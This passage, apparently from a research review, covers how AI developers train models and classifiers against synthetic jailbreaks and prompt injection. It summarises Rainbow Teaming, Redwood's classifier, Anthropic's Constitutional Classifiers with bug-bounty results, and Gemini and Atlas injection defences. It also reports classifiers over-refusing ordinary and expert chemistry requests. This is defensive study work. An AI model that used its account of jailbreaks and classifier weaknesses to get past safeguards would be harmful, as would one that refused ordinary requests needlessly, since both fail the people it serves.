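The assistant also offered verdicts and draft reports, and people deferred to it more on these. It flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although only 51 attacks succeeded by the study's measure. Students submitted 150 of the 160 reports it drafted unedited. This is a good reason to have separate people validate questions, as in *Models in the Loop*, without seeing a machine's verdict first.

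Experienced testers may use suggestions more selectively. In a small study of practitioners in Deng, Jha and colleagues' *PersonaTeaming* (2026), those who edited the suggested attacks more tended to succeed more often. Several used suggestions when they were stuck and did not follow them closely. For attacks on image generators, *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) instead had people write the first prompts and language models expand them. This kept the success rate similar and covered many more places.

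For hard questions, a language model can write the first draft. In *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024), a model wrote problems that each combined two mathematical skills, and people checked and refined them. Models' success rates on the new problems were roughly the square of their rates on the original dataset, as one would expect if each problem required two separate skills. A model that solved 80% of the original problems would solve about 64% of the new ones.

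A question that is harder for people is not necessarily harder for a model. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) compared an instructor's quiz questions with ChatGPT questions that the same instructor had approved. Students scored 74% on ChatGPT's questions and 83% on the instructor's, but ChatGPT's were closer to the textbook's wording, which could make them easier for a model that can see the text.

In other recent projects, experts write the questions and use models only to test them. The physicists who wrote *CMT-Benchmark* (2025) tried draft questions on several models to find ambiguities and make the questions harder. For *EuroExec* (2026), a set of questions on business decisions, writers revised each question or its marking checklist until a model's answer no longer passed, which took about 30 attempts on average. Repeated revision can also produce a question that models fail because it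 is unclear. *WorldBench* (2026), whose writers revised questions about images until at least one leading model failed, warns about this problem and adds human review.

Reviewing generated questions requires people who can still tell a hard question from a faulty one. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that they become scarce as models approach the limits of human expertise, and that making a problem longer or more complex often adds more ambiguity than real difficulty. A question generator can save an expert time on drafting, but the expert still has to work out whether the answer is right.

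## Language models trained on machine-written attacks

People who attack a chatbot usually want it to do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a chemical weapon. Developers train the model to refuse these requests, or train a separate classifier to detect and block them. Either kind of training can use machine-written attacks. As in the question-answering trial, the question is whether the finished system is harder for new people to break.

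Anthropic has used bug bounties, which pay people for the failures they report, to test systems trained mainly on synthetic data. Participants found few serious failures in thousands of hours. But the bounties tested whole systems, so they can't show how much of the protection came from the synthetic attacks.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and red-teamers are people who look for such failures on a developer's behalf.

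### What counts as breaking a model

A forbidden request, unlike a question about a passage, has no single correct answer, so another language model usually judges whether the response was harmful. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) checked such judges on 100 responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (83%). The judge in their cybersecurity test was less reliable, counting every attack on four models as a success, while a human expert counted 80% to 94% of them.

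A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, but it would then be useless. A low rate of successful attacks therefore means little without the rate at which the model refuses ordinary requests.

The average error rate also matters less than it does in question answering, because one success may be enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

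$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the chance of success per attempt, *p*, is 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds a working method can reuse and share it, so researchers also measure how long the first success takes and whether a single method works on most forbidden questions (a universal jailbreak).

### Early tests with human attackers

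Dinan and colleagues retrained their detector of offensive messages on human attacks and recorded how hard it was to fool. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

Weaker attackers can't explain this drop, because the original detector was tested on the same messages. In the third round it missed 83% of them, compared with 19% for the retrained one. But the improvement was partly specific to the task. When workers wrote replies within a conversation instead of single messages, their average score against the newest detector rose to 2.89.

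Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, focused more on rare failures. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they trained a classifier to block any story continuation in which a character gets hurt, a rule they chose as a harmless stand-in for preventing catastrophes. Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure before adversarial training and 44 minutes after it.

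An ordinary test would not have shown this improvement. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious continuations from the usual source.

About two thirds of the adversarial training examples were machine-written. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful attacks, and a program kept the paraphrases that the classifier classified as safe. When people labelled these, only 21% described an injury. The other paraphrases had dropped the injury, so the classifier was right about them. BART had a similar problem, in that the hard questions it wrote often didn't have the intended answer.

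The paraphrases still seem to have helped. Contractors attacked four versions of the classifier without knowing which one they had, and they took longer to find failures with each added source of adversarial data, including the paraphrases. All four versions were trained on the same number of examples, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the machine-written data. However, the machine-written data consisted of variations on human attacks, with human labels.

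The classifiers also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This mattered little because the story generator could try another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of its users' harmless requests would be far less useful.

### Training on a generator's attacks and then running it again

Rainbow Teaming automatically fills a grid of risk categories and attack styles with prompts, repeatedly rewriting them and keeping those that draw the worst responses. Samvelyan and colleagues ran it 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small open model from Meta, and got 1,500 prompts. They paired 1,200 of these with safe refusals from a larger model, fine-tuned the small model on the pairs, and kept the other 300 prompts for testing.

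| Test | Successful attacks before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 held-out prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| A new run of Rainbow Teaming against the trained model | 92% | 39% |
| A different automated method, on a public set of harmful requests | 14% | 0% |

Results on the held-out prompts made the improvement look much larger than it was, because those prompts came from the same process as the training prompts and had been written for the old model. When the generator searched for weaknesses in the new model, it still filled more than a third of its grid with successful attacks.

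Even the second test is weaker evidence than an attack by new people, because the generator reused the categories, styles and rewriting model that had produced the training data. New people can try something outside the grid. The third test is some evidence of a broader benefit, but that method had rarely succeeded in the first place.

This experiment isolates the effect of training on synthetic attacks and refusals, because nothing else about the model changed. It doesn't show whether the attacks needed to be adversarial, or how they compare with human-written ones. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one point, and its helpfulness score fell slightly. These measures would detect unnecessary refusals only indirectly.

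Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that Meta used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. In the original experiments, a full run against Llama 3 8B still ended with an attack success rate of about 92%. It's unclear how much of the generated data that model had been trained on.

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, come closer to testing whether adversarial content matters. They took 1,000 harmful requests from STAR-1, an existing safety dataset, and had a language model rewrite each one until it got past a strong model. The strong model then explained what was wrong with the request and refused it. Training a 7B reasoning model on the results cut the average success rate of attacks on four benchmarks from 66.7% to 6.7%. Training on STAR-1 itself cut it to 46.9%.

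Both datasets have about 1,000 examples, so quantity can't explain the difference. The rewritten requests and the new explanations may both have contributed. The benchmarks are also fixed sets of prompts scored by an automatic judge, and this kind of test seemed to give far too optimistic results for Rainbow Teaming.

### Constitutional Classifiers against human red-teamers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put a system trained on synthetic data in front of people. They left Anthropic's Claude model unchanged and added two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. The training data came from a process with four main steps:

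1. People write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted subjects in plain language.
2. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests on these subjects, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. The pipeline translates and paraphrases this material and combines it with known jailbreak styles.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks.

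The researchers also added a collection of harmless conversations. Unlike BART, the pipeline doesn't need a large set of human attacks to imitate, but it still uses human knowledge of what to forbid and how people have broken models before.

In the human test, participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimates that 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions their method got the model to answer. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model.

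The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour on the central estimate. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's to count, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

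The researchers believe that even these figures exaggerate the harm, because the best reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading. But the system they tested was not practical. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version was practical, but the researchers tested it only with automated evaluations:

| | Prototype | Later version |
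|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | About 183 active people | A program that combined known and new jailbreaks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak in 113 reports | Blocked over 95% of held-out attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
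| Extra computing cost | Not reported | 23.7% |

The 2025 study therefore tested one system against people and showed that a different one was practical to run. The researchers partly addressed this by using the later method to train classifiers on the original subject, then testing them on a tenth of the red-teamers' prompts. With ordinary safety training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. The prototype's classifiers reduced this to 0.5%, and the newer ones reduced it further while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. However, the red-teamers had not designed these attacks to beat the newer classifiers, so this test has the same weakness as Rainbow Teaming's held-out prompts.

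Although the average refusal rate is low, refusals would affect some users more than others. The later classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in a harder test written for graduate-level scientists. The people with the best reasons to ask detailed chemistry questions would probably be refused most often.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had people attack systems that were cheap enough to deploy. Red-teamers had eight forbidden questions, and the top reward rose from $25,000 to $35,000 during the work. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The researchers compared four systems:

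- an updated version of the 2025 design
- an "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt
- a two-stage system in which a small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one
- a production system whose first stage is a very cheap check on the guarded model's internal activity.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design |
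|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and did not get the system to answer all eight questions. Four attacks on the 2025 design did, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. This result is much stronger evidence than the 2025 test of the prototype, because the production system refused only one in 2,000 ordinary requests.

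The ranking of the four systems is less certain because it depends on very few successes. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turned up independently, the chance of finding one or none would be

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

So the production system could easily have had this result without being any more robust than the 2025 design. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000, which is somewhat better evidence that the newer designs are harder to break. But the systems guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through.

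The comparison also provides little evidence about synthetic data. For the exchange classifier, the researchers reused their ordinary prompt classifier without any special training and gave it the answers as well as the prompts. If that system really was harder to break than the 2025 design, the reason was probably its access to the answers rather than its training data.

### What the synthetic data contributed

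The best evidence on the training data itself comes from automated tests in the 2025 study. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more synthetic data were more robust at the same rate of false alarms. Using more kinds of paraphrase and transformation generally helped too. A small Claude model trained on the full data also did better than a larger one given only instructions, or instructions and 32 examples.

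Some of the most useful synthetic data was harmless. Including machine-written examples of permitted subjects improved robustness by over 40%. These examples help because a classifier that can't distinguish a question about cleaning products from one about weapons needs a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

The machine-written attacks improved the prototype, but the researchers left them out of the later version. The same process also produced examples that were supposed to be harmless, but these were too close to the forbidden subjects and made the labels unreliable.

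None of these experiments compares synthetic attacks with an equal number of human ones. In preliminary work, Sharma and colleagues found that the benefits of fine-tuning a model on successful red-team attacks didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from text to code. That is a reason to doubt that past attacks are enough, but the researchers trained the model itself instead of a separate classifier.

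The newer classifiers may not have been trained purely on synthetic data either. For one test, Cunningham and colleagues used only conversations from red-teamers whose work had never gone into classifier training, which implies that some other red-teamers' work had.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An AI agent that browses the web or handles email faces a different kind of attack called prompt injection, in which somebody puts instructions into a page or message, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. The user is the victim, so the agent has to ignore the planted instructions and finish the task rather than refuse it.

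Google DeepMind has trained its Gemini models against these attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) first evaluates defences with fixed attacks, then with adaptive ones, which change in response to the defence. It then describes adversarial fine-tuning, tests Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks, and combines the training with other defences. Testing the trained model with adaptive attacks avoids the main weakness of a held-out set, although an automated attacker may still miss attacks that a person would try.

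OpenAI repeatedly attacks and retrains the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red-teaming based on reinforcement learning, meant to find exploits before criminals use them. According to company statements quoted by ITPro, the automated attacker learns from its own successes and failures, and each new version of the agent trains against the best attacker so far. The attacker and the agent improve together, as in self-play on reasoning tasks.

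The training concentrates on attacks that currently work. Kaushik and colleagues found that this choice hurt results on outside datasets. It could also make an agent more likely to treat ordinary web pages as attacks, so developers need to check its performance on normal tasks after each round.

OpenAI doesn't expect the loop to end prompt injection. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that the problem, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

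### People, programs and people with programs

Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people but may not find the same failures. Ziegler and colleagues measured how much a tool helped people attack the same classifiers. The tool suggested wording changes that would make the classifier less likely to flag the text. With it, the time contractors needed to find a failure fell from 20 minutes to 13 for the original classifier and from 44 to 26 for the adversarially trained one.

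Training doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, both with and without the tool. But contractors with the tool broke the trained classifier almost as quickly as contractors without it had broken the original. A defence that looks strong against unaided people may look much weaker against attackers with better software.

The Anthropic studies suggest the same thing. In the bounty programme, 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system produced no attack that got it to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Those experts differed from the bounty participants in both skill and tools, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

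The attacker's skill probably matters a good deal. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors tended to find borderline cases, while the researchers, using the same tool, found clearer and more serious failures. In 2022, the team also tried and failed to train a language model to replace the human attackers. This now seems possible, judging by attackers trained with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's.

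Some participants in the 2025 bounty used other language models to develop their attacks, so human and automated attacks are also not always distinct in practice. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their own deployments that developers need regular human red-teaming, because a team that relies only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases. To compare the approaches directly, researchers could give people, a program, and people using the program the same budget to attack the same system, then count the failures that only one of the three groups found.
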